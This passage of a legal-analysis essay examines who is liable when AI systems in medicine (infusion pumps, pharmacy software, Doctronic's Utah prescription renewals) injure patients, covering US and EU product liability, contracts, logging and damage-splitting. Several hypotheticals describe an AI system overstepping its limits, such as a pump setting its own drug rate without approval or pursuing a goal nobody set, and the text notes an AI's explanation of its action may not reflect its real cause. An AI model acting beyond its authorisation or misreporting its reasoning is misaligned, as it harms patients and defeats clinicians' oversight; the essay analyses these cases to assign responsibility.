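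De Snaijer writes only about the surgeon's own criminal liability. A Swiss patient's claim for compensation is a separate question.

### The institution that chose and configured the system

A hospital can be liable for its own carelessness as well as its employees'. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that hospitals must use reasonable care to keep their facilities and equipment safe, choose competent physicians, oversee everyone who practises medicine on their premises, and adopt and enforce adequate rules. Other states define the hospital's duty differently. A claim over an AI intermediary would fit most easily under the duties concerning equipment or rules.

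The GPhC's list for pharmacy owners shows what reasonable care could mean. Owners should check that an AI tool is safe and suits its intended purpose, assess the risks, train staff in its limitations, and review its performance as part of routine quality control. Inspectors will look for evidence of this. The GPhC doesn't assess the tools itself, so an owner can't treat the pharmacy's registration as approval of its software. The UK's medicines and devices agency regulates many of these tools as medical devices.

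Much of an institution's responsibility comes from how it sets up the product. Two hospitals could buy the same pump and only one might set it to block a drip when the pressure is already below the target. The hospital also decides who receives an unanswered question and how many other questions that person gets during a shift. In Pablo Garcia's case, UCSF's software let staff dismiss the overdose warning, and the hospital had removed the pharmacist's check on the robot.

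A hospital isn't necessarily careless if it turns off an alert after checking its records and finding the alert useless. It would have a weaker defence if it turned off the same alert because staff found it annoying, even if the decision turned out to be right.

An institution also has to act on what it learns. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported that outside testers who tried to misuse Doctronic's system had found potential vulnerabilities. The office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely, but an organisation that knows about a weakness can't easily argue later that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

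Staff mistakes often won't break the chain of causation between the hospital's carelessness and the injury. Busy nurses are known to work around bedside scanners, so a hospital should plan for that. The hospital would have a stronger argument if the system gave a clear warning and a doctor understood it but went ahead for no good reason. It might also have a defence if the vendor changed the software without notice after the hospital had tested it, although it would have to explain why it allowed unannounced updates.

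### The "moral crumple zone"

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people in automated systems can absorb the blame when the system fails, much as the front of a car is designed to crumple in a crash and protect the people inside. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447. In both, much of the public blame fell on the operators, although the design of the system had contributed to their mistakes.

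Garcia's nurse could easily have ended up in this position. She gave him the tablets, but she hadn't designed the ordering screen, set the alerts or approved the dose. The GPhC's insistence on personal accountability could put a pharmacist in the same position if they have to use software the owner chose and have only seconds to check each result.

Software makers can also make the problem worse by trying to protect themselves. In *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, Sparrow and Hatherley (2019) expect that worries about liability would lead makers to flag anything that might be relevant, and that doctors would then have to read all of it. If the software flags 60 items in a chart and only one matters, the doctor has technically been warned about that item but may still miss it.

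A different worry is that nobody will be responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that a machine that learns can behave in ways its makers and operators could neither predict nor control, so blaming them would be unfair.

Ordinary duties already cover the human decisions around the machine, including choosing it, testing it, setting its limits and deciding who will monitor it. A hospital that skips the tests can be careless even if it didn't predict the exact error. In *Darling*, the court accepted that a hospital could be liable for failing to require a specialist's opinion, and the same reasoning could apply to a hospital that let software act without a second check.

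This answers Matthias well in most cases, but it doesn't fully answer Elish, who worries that the wrong person will be blamed. Negligence law offers some protection, since a nurse with no real control should have a defence. But she may need the hospital's records to prove she had no real control, and her employer can discipline her long before a court hears the case.

Sometimes an AI intermediary injures a patient even though everyone involved took reasonable care, and the patient then gets no compensation under negligence law. The same is true of unavoidable injuries in ordinary medicine, so this is a gap in compensation more than in responsibility.

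### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

Few malpractice verdicts involve AI, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge hypothetical cases. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave about 2,000 US adults one of four versions of a story in which a patient was harmed. The AI recommended either standard or non-standard treatment, and the doctor either followed or rejected the advice. Participants judged the doctor more favourably for following a recommendation of standard treatment, but rejecting a recommendation of non-standard treatment did not similarly improve their judgment of the doctor.

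*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025) tested a missed diagnosis. The 1,334 participants read about a radiologist who had overlooked either a brain bleed or lung cancer. They then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table gives the share who thought the radiologist had not:

| What participants read about the AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
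|---|---|---|
| The radiologist didn't use AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI missed the problem too | 50% | 64% |
| The AI found the problem, but the radiologist didn't | 73% | 79% |

Blame clearly increased when the AI disagreed with the radiologist, but changed little when it agreed. A doctor who worries about being sued may therefore accept an AI's warning even when it is probably a false alarm.

When participants learned that half of the AI's positive findings were wrong, the share who blamed the radiologist for missing the bleed fell from 73% to 49%. The effect was smaller in the cancer case. A doctor who rejects an AI's warning therefore has reason to want the jury to hear how often the system is wrong.

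The participants read short descriptions and answered alone. Real jurors hear expert witnesses, get instructions from a judge and discuss the case, so the percentages don't predict actual verdicts. The difference in answers between the versions is more informative, because each participant was randomly assigned a version.

In both experiments, the AI advised a doctor, who then made the decision. Neither tested an AI that relays or carries out a professional's instruction. It is hard to guess how jurors would treat a doctor whose name is on an AI renewal but who never saw the request. They might blame the doctor for not looking, or they might mainly blame the company that decided no doctor needed to look. A useful experiment would keep the injury the same and vary only whether the doctor had reviewed the renewal.

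### How Doctronic's contracts move the risk

Two contracts affect a Utah patient harmed by a Doctronic prescription renewal: the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with the company, and Doctronic's *Terms of Service*, which the patient has to accept.

| Issue | Agreement with the state | Patient's terms, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal claims | Preserves existing legal remedies for anyone harmed | Sends most disputes to individual arbitration |
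| Doctor–patient relationship | Creates none | Creates one with the doctor named on the renewal |
| Damages | No cap | Limits the company's liability to its insurance cover and excludes punitive and indirect damages |
| Malpractice insurance | No specific requirement | Mentions insurance but gives no amount |
| Medical records | Waives a telehealth rule on keeping records and giving patients access | Promises to retain records where the law requires it |

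Arbitration replaces a judge and jury with a private decision-maker. A patient can opt out by sending written notice to an address in San Francisco within 30 days of first registering or agreeing to the terms. A drug may take months to cause noticeable harm, so the deadline may pass before the patient knows of any problem. Small claims can still go to court, and the company may have to cover some costs if arbitration would be prohibitively expensive compared with a lawsuit.

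The terms also ban class actions, so if one software fault led to 200 unsafe renewals, each patient would normally have to bring a separate claim. The state's agreement preserves patients' legal remedies but doesn't stop the company from asking them to give up a jury trial.

Doctronic's terms on the doctor–patient relationship have changed. Doctronic (2024) denied that using its service created one, and warned that the service was "frequently incorrect". Nonalgorithmic relays a similar criticism of the company's terms by Jaiswal and colleagues, published in August 2026. But Doctronic's *Terms of Service* from June 2026 already created a relationship for Utah renewals, and the November version does too. The denial now applies only to the free AI tool.

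That change helps patients, since many states don't allow a malpractice claim without such a relationship. It could also put the named doctor in a difficult position, because under the terms every renewal is that doctor's practice of medicine, whether or not the doctor reviews it, and most renewals in the pilot's last phase would go unreviewed.

The state has agreed not to discipline a doctor just for being the named prescriber, as long as the doctor doesn't deal directly with the patient or another health provider. This agreement protects the doctor's licence but doesn't stop a patient from bringing a claim. The doctor could look like a moral crumple zone, a person who bears responsibility for decisions made by software.

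However, the AI issues renewals under that doctor's protocol, and the doctor can fairly be asked to defend it. If the protocol allowed metformin renewals without a recent kidney test, a patient could argue that the doctor was careless to approve it, even if the doctor never saw that patient's request. The argument would be weaker if the protocol was sound and the software had failed to follow it.

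Federal drug law requires a licensed practitioner to prescribe, and Utah can't waive that requirement. Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* summarises a New England Journal of Medicine article on whether AI prescribing conflicts with this law. Naming a licensed doctor may help the company comply, but it isn't clear that a name is enough when the doctor hasn't looked at the request.

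The signed agreement does not specifically require Doctronic to carry **malpractice insurance**, only to have the financial resources to use the technology responsibly. However, Sheppard Mullin refers to contractual malpractice coverage for the AI's decisions, and Nonalgorithmic reports that Doctronic carries malpractice insurance.

The amount of cover matters because it also sets the cap on damages. If the applicable policy paid up to $1 million and a patient's losses came to $3 million, the company would owe at most $1 million under its terms. That is still far more than the general cap, which is the greater of $200 and what the user paid in the past six months. The insurance cap refers to the company's liability, so a claim against the doctor personally may fall outside it. The terms also state that some liability can't legally be limited.

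The **record-keeping waiver** could make any of these claims harder to prove. Utah normally requires telehealth providers to create and keep medical records and make them available to patients, but the agreement exempts Doctronic's AI from that rule. However, the company's proposal, which is part of the agreement, promises to log every decision point and make the log available for review. A patient would need that log to show what the AI asked and how it used the answers. Privacy laws still apply and may give the patient another way to get the information, or an arbitrator could order the company to produce it.

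The agreement also requires Doctronic to hold the state's AI office and licensing division harmless from claims that arise from Doctronic's work under the agreement. Within 30 days of the agreement's end, Doctronic must report any harm to users and any legal action against it. Since arbitration is usually private, that report could be one of the few ways for the public to learn about a claim.

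## When the company behind the AI is liable, and how damages are split

A hospital can test a pump, set its limits and decide who responds to its prompts, but it usually can't rewrite the software. If the software caused the injury, the patient may have a claim against the company that made it. Sometimes that company also runs the service, as Doctronic does in Utah.

### Three claims against the maker

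In the United States, a **design defect** claim is about the product. In many states the patient must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. A **warning** claim is about what the maker told people about a risk it knew of or should have known of. **Negligence** is about how the company behaved, for example whether it tested the software and acted on complaints. One failure can support all three:

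| Failure | Design | Warning | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy software changes weekly methotrexate to daily | It could have copied the frequency exactly | The maker didn't tell pharmacies that frequencies could change | The maker never tested drugs that patients take weekly |
| A pump starts nicardipine at a pressure of 96 | It could have compared the reading with the target | The maker didn't explain that the pump ignores the cuff | The maker knew of similar incidents and did nothing |
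| A pump sets its own lower rate | It could have asked first | The maker didn't disclose that the pump could change a rate | The maker never tested what happens when a doctor doesn't reply |

The methotrexate claim is probably the easiest to prove, because a jury can compare the doctor's order with the label. The second claim is harder because the pump followed its order, and the maker can argue that checking the order was the neurologist's job. That argument is weaker if the maker sold the pump as a safety check.

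In a design dispute, the court may weigh the cost of a safety feature against the harm it would prevent. Suppose hospitals use a pump for 2 million orders, and one order in 100,000 leads to an injury that a pressure check would have prevented. That makes 20 injuries, which cost $10 million at $500,000 each. If the check costs $1 million to build and wrongly delays 10,000 drips at an average cost of $300, it costs $4 million in total, so leaving it out is hard to defend. If it wrongly delayed 40,000 drips, it would cost $13 million, and the maker would have a reasonable defence.

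Federal law can block some of these claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court barred most state-law claims over the safety of devices that had passed the FDA's most demanding review. Infusion pumps usually reach the market by a quicker route, which gives their makers much less protection.

### Whether software is a product in the United States

Courts have no single rule for when the company behind an AI is liable. The American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law, which many courts consult, defines a product as tangible property sold commercially. It also counts other things, such as electricity, as products if they are distributed and used in a similar way.

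Liability is fairly simple when the faulty software is inside a machine, because the patient can sue over the whole machine. In *Singh v. Edwards Lifesciences* (2009), a Washington appeals court upheld a verdict against the maker of a heart monitor after a software fault overheated a catheter and burned a patient's heart.

Courts have disagreed more about software sold by itself. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that a tool for scoring the risk of releasing defendants before trial was not a product under New Jersey law, because it wasn't tangible and it supplied information to judges. But in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), which has no connection with Pablo Garcia, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the maker of a chatbot app. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about design defects, but not for claims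 about the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed that decision.

A rewritten discharge letter could fall on either side of that distinction. The patient would argue that the software was defective because it had no check on doses. The maker would reply that the harm came from words in a letter. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a guidebook to wild mushrooms, and the court refused to treat the book's contents as a product. However, it suggested that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might be a product. Software designed to rewrite letters faithfully seems to fit that description if it doubles a dose.

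A company that runs its own software has another possible defence, because US product liability generally doesn't cover services. Doctronic could argue that it sells renewals and never supplies its software to patients. A patient could still claim negligence, but would then have to prove that someone was careless.

### When warning the clinician is enough

A maker may invoke the learned intermediary doctrine by arguing that it adequately warned the clinician. Courts sometimes apply the doctrine generously. Yao cites *Centocor v. Hamilton* (2012), in which the Texas Supreme Court applied it even though the drug's maker had also marketed to patients.

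Yao would make the professional responsible for checking an AI system's answer if the system adequately disclosed its uncertainty, sources and limitations. A general warning that "AI can make mistakes" would not be enough. A doctor warned that the software had no access to laboratory results would know to check them before renewing metformin.

The defence depends on a clinician who can use the warning in deciding about the patient. In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), a man caught polio after receiving a vaccine at a mass clinic. No doctor had weighed each person's risk there, so a federal appeals court held that the maker had to ensure a warning reached the people taking the vaccine.

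An AI renewal that no clinician reviews resembles that clinic. As long as doctors approve every Doctronic renewal, the company can argue that an informed doctor made the decision. If doctors later review only 5–10% of renewals, that argument fails for most patients. The company might reply that it warned the doctor who approved the protocol, but that doctor would not have considered whether the patient's kidneys had weakened.

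The same problem can arise when a clinician reviews the output in name only. A pharmacist who has four seconds for each label can't make much use of a warning. Even a perfect warning is a defense only to the claim that the maker failed to warn. The patient can still argue that the maker should have designed the software to stop when a kidney result was missing.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

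California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from defending a claim by arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm (*Civil Code section 1714.46*, Public.Law). The rule covers hospitals and doctors as well as developers. A California Legislature analysis gives the example of an AI that misdiagnoses a patient.

The law may not change many outcomes. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no case in which the defence had succeeded. The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) calls the law a "simple but powerful guardrail", but one of the law's supporters told the committee it would not make a patient's case easier to prove. The patient must still prove every part of the claim.

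Technology companies and the California Chamber of Commerce feared the bill would exclude relevant evidence about how an AI system worked. In September 2025, the Legislature amended the bill to clarify which defences and evidence remain available. A defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that another person or organisation was at fault.

If a pump in a California hospital lowers a dose without human approval, the hospital can't defend itself by arguing that the pump acted autonomously. It can argue that the original bleed caused all the damage, or that the developer was mainly at fault. It probably can't ask the jury to assign part of the fault to the pump, because the law mentions only the fault of a "person or entity", and giving the AI a share would bring back part of the defence that the law removed.

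Defendants have a better chance of contesting foreseeability. A developer might argue that no reasonable test would have revealed the error, relying on much of the same evidence it would have used to show that the AI acted autonomously. The result may depend on how specifically the court describes the error. Perhaps nobody predicted that the software would change this patient's methotrexate from weekly to daily, but any developer could predict that a language model would sometimes change a dose. Yao finds the broader description useful for showing that a developer owed some care, but notes that it doesn't settle how to divide fault among several parties.

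### The European Union's new directive

European patients will find it easier to hold AI developers liable. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats these developers as manufacturers and covers software whether it runs on a device, over a network or as a subscription service. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive it replaces.

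The patient doesn't have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how a product works with other products, which would help in a claim over a pump that did not respond to the cuff. They must also consider whether a product meant to prevent harm failed to do so, such as when a prescription checker misses an overdose. A company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

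Warnings have less effect than under US law, because they can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A maker could tell every doctor that its software sometimes changes weekly doses to daily ones and still be liable.

#### Evidence and presumptions

A patient who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The company may have to compile new documents and explain technical material clearly. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets.

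The court must presume that the product was defective if any of these is true:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence it was required to disclose.
- The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. This includes lacking a log that the law required.
- An obvious malfunction caused the harm.

Once the patient has established a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury if the injury is typical of it. If pharmacy software changed a weekly methotrexate dose to a daily one and the patient's blood counts fell sharply, the presumption should apply.

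When the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the patient needs to show only that a defect, or its link with the injury, is likely. The patient doesn't have to explain how the AI model works. This easier standard could make a large difference in countries whose courts normally require a high degree of probability. It may add less in Ireland, where a claimant ordinarily has to show only that something is more likely than not. The company can rebut all of these presumptions.

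#### Updates and modified systems

A manufacturer can usually avoid liability if the defect arose after it released the product. It loses that defence if the defect came from software or an update under its control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. But it isn't responsible for an owner's failure to install a security update, so a hospital that ignores one for six months may itself be liable under national law for the consequences.

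An update can also bring an old machine under the new rules. Suppose a company sold a pump in 2024 that could deliver only fixed rates, and an update in 2027 lets it set its own rates. If that change increases the danger and the original risk assessment didn't cover it, the update is probably a "substantial modification", and the law then treats the pump as newly placed on the market. A routine bug fix wouldn't have this effect.

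Hospitals can also be manufacturers. The directive's definition includes an organisation that develops a product for its own use, and anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and puts it into service. A European hospital that builds its own discharge-letter system from an openly available model could therefore be liable for a doubled dose even if it was not at fault. It is less clear whether writing a long prompt is enough to make a hospital a manufacturer.

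#### Limits of the directive

The directive excludes information as such, so European courts may have the same difficulty with discharge letters as American courts. In *VI v. Krone* (2021), a newspaper column told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction, but the EU's Court of Justice held under the old directive that the newspaper wasn't a defective product. A patient who received a garbled letter would need to argue that the software that produced it was defective.

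A company can also escape liability by proving that the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect while the product was under its control. That would be hard to prove for an error as well known as a language model changing a dose. Countries may limit this defence, but Germany's draft law kept it for nearly all products, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*.

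#### National laws

Each EU country has to put the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026, and some will be late. Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had adopted laws by August, according to LexBlog's *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025, since updated). Germany's parliament passed its law in October, and it takes effect on 9 December (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). In September, the Drug and Device Law Blog (2026) listed seven countries, including France and Ireland, that had not yet published draft legislation.

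Austria was also on that list. It has since published a ministry draft, but Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, found that no government bill was before parliament on 4 December. A patient generally can't sue a private company directly under a directive the country hasn't implemented. National courts must interpret existing law to fit the directive where they can, but an old statute may not allow that.

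Britain and Switzerland are outside the directive, and their product liability laws still largely follow the 1985 version.

### Dividing fault by who departed from the plan

These laws help a patient reach the company, but they don't explain how to compare its fault with a doctor's. Yao proposes that courts examine the one step that caused the harm and ask four questions that a log could answer:

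1. Did a person set an overall goal?
2. Do the recorded steps connect that goal with the harmful action?
3. Was the action within the system's stated abilities and permissions?
4. Did the system take a high-risk action, such as an irreversible one, without confirmation?

If the system used an unauthorised method to reach an authorised goal, Yao compares it to an independent contractor. A client who specifies only the result is usually not liable for the contractor's methods. If the system pursued a goal nobody set, Yao compares it to an employee on a "frolic", a departure from work so large that the employer is no longer vicariously liable. The user is then not responsible, and the developer is strictly liable for a design that allowed the departure.

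Yao treats software as a tool if a person controls it step by step, and applies ordinary product liability to its errors. If a professional acts on an AI's advice, fault depends largely on whether the system disclosed enough for the professional to question that advice.

This works well for a pump that sets its own rate. The neurologist wanted a pressure of 100 to 120 and authorised a fixed rate, but the pump set a different one. Because that method was unauthorised, responsibility moves from the neurologist to the developer or the hospital that deployed the pump.

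But the comparison with a contractor is weaker than it looks. A client can escape liability partly because the injured person can sue the contractor. Nobody can sue the pump, so Yao would have the injured person sue the developer or hospital instead. That may be fair, but it is a policy choice that goes beyond the old rule.

The test also works poorly when nobody departs from the plan. A pump that starts nicardipine at a reading of 96 has followed the neurologist's order exactly. An AI that renews metformin without a kidney result may have followed every step of its protocol. Yao would also require systems to check periodically that they still serve the user's goals, so a court could fault a developer for omitting that check. But that is a design defect claim, and looking for a departure from the plan adds little to it.

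### Making the recipient responsible

Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, argues from Promise Theory, a model of cooperation in which each independent participant can promise only its own behaviour. Because the recipient of an instruction decides whether to accept it, responsibility lies with whoever accepts it. On this view, an AI agent is responsible for acting on a language model's reply, even a bad one, and the agent's owner is ultimately responsible for the agent.

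This view works better for the missed mismatch. The pump had a reading of 96 but accepted an order meant for a patient at 168, so the hospital, which owns the pump, is responsible for that failure.

| Event | Yao's test | Downstream view |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy software changes weekly methotrexate to daily | Ordinary product liability | The pharmacy accepted the new wording |
| The pump starts the drip at 96, as ordered | No clear departure | The hospital's pump accepted the order |
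| The pump sets its own lower rate | The developer or hospital allowed an unauthorised method | The hospital owns the pump |
| An AI renews metformin without a kidney result | No clear departure | Doctronic's system accepted an incomplete record |

But the downstream view would ultimately hold the patient responsible. Pablo Garcia accepted 38½ tablets from a nurse, who had accepted them from a robot. Burgess gives the end user "the final responsibility" for using the service, but also makes the AI agent responsible for protecting the user from harm. Garcia needed that protection because he was 16 and couldn't judge the dose, and his acceptance of the tablets shouldn't count against him.

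Courts regularly blame the provider of an input, though Burgess thinks that doing so is "bound to end in frustration and conflict". In *Norton*, the cardiologist who wrote the ambiguous order was negligent, and so was the nurse who accepted it. Burgess's theory is closer to the law in allowing negligent policies on either side to shift the blame. Burgess also expects terms and conditions to transfer much of the responsibility to users, but the EU directive forbids a company from using a contract to limit its liability to an injured person.

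Acceptance is good evidence of fault when the recipient had the relevant facts and could refuse. A nurse who could see the reading of 96 and stop the drip met both conditions, but a pharmacist who couldn't open the patient's hospital record lacked the facts. With these conditions, the downstream view is close to how courts have treated nurses and pharmacists, and it covers cases in which there is no departure under Yao's test.

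### What the log must contain

Both approaches need a record of what the system received and what it did. For the nicardipine order, it might look like this:

| Entry | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 14:28: start nicardipine, target 100–120; chart showed 168 | Whether the order was reasonable |
| System's version | Start at 5 mg an hour | Whether the software changed the order |
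| Data the system had | 14:30: cuff read 96 | Whether it could have noticed the mismatch |
| Query | 14:31: asked the neurologist, with the new reading | Whether it raised the problem clearly |
| Reply | 14:33: "Start" | Who made the final decision |
| Action | 14:34: drip started at 5 mg an hour | Whether the system followed the reply |

The log should also identify the software version and the hospital's settings. Otherwise nobody may be able to tell whether the developer left out a pressure limit or the hospital turned it off. The log should also record unsuccessful searches, with entries such as "Kidney result: none found", because a blank wouldn't show whether the software had looked.

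An AI model's explanation of its action is weaker evidence than the inputs, outputs and commands, because the explanation may not describe what caused the action.

The patient may be suing the company that controls the log, so Yao wants records that reveal tampering. If the log is missing or selective, a court could assume that the missing records would have hurt the company's case, or make the company prove that it wasn't at fault. The EU directive's presumptions cover some of these cases, but a patient elsewhere may have to persuade a judge to make that assumption.

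### Splitting $1,000,000

Suppose the nicardipine drip lowers the man's blood pressure too far and injures his brain. The neurologist signed the order without asking for a current reading. The hospital never tested how the pump responded to low readings. The developer's software received the reading of 96 but never compared it with the target. A jury sets the damages at $1,000,000 and assigns 30% of the fault to the doctor, 25% to the hospital and 45% to the developer, which is bankrupt and can pay nothing.

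Under **several liability**, each defendant pays only its own share of the damages. Under **joint and several liability**, the patient can collect the full amount from any defendant who can pay, and the defendants then divide the cost among themselves.

| | Share of fault | Everyone can pay | Several liability, developer bankrupt | Joint liability, developer bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 30% | $300,000 | $300,000 | $545,455 |
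| Hospital | 25% | $250,000 | $250,000 | $454,545 |
| Developer | 45% | $450,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Patient receives | | $1,000,000 | $550,000 | $1,000,000 |

The last column assumes that the doctor and the hospital can both pay, and that they divide the missing $450,000 in proportion to their fault, 30 to 25. Under several liability, the patient bears the loss from the bankruptcy. Joint liability instead makes the doctor pay almost twice the share the jury assigned, because a company the doctor may not have chosen went bankrupt.

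States choose between these rules or combine them. Utah generally uses several liability, so a patient harmed by a renewal there would bear the loss if one of the companies at fault went bankrupt. California makes defendants jointly liable for economic losses, such as medical bills and lost wages, but only severally liable for pain and suffering. If $600,000 of the man's damages were economic, he would recover all of that from the doctor and hospital, plus 55% of the other $400,000:

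$600,000 + 0.55 × $400,000 = $820,000

The EU directive gives a different result if the developer can pay. A mistake by a doctor or hospital doesn't reduce a company's liability for a defective product, so the man could collect the full $1,000,000 from the developer. The developer might then recover part of that from the others under national law. If the developer were outside the EU and bankrupt, the man could also claim against the importer or the developer's authorised representative in the EU.

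#### Facts that would change the percentages

The figures below are invented, but they show how one new fact could change the split and what the patient would receive under several liability if the developer were bankrupt:

| New fact | Doctor | Hospital | Developer | Patient receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 25% | 45% | $550,000 |
| The pump sent the reading of 96, and the doctor answered "start" without reading it | 60% | 20% | 20% | $800,000 |
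| The pump had a low-pressure block, but the hospital turned it off to reduce alarms | 15% | 60% | 25% | $750,000 |
| The developer removed the block in an update and told nobody | 15% | 10% | 75% | $250,000 |
| The doctor asked for a current reading, and the hospital's system returned an old one | 10% | 45% | 45% | $550,000 |

The last new fact matters a great deal to the doctor and the hospital but makes no difference to the patient. However, each percentage point of responsibility shifted from either of them to the bankrupt developer costs the patient $10,000. The doctor and hospital therefore have good reason to blame the developer, which may have nobody in court to defend it. The patient's lawyer may end up arguing that the software worked well enough and the people using it were careless, even if the log contains evidence to the contrary.
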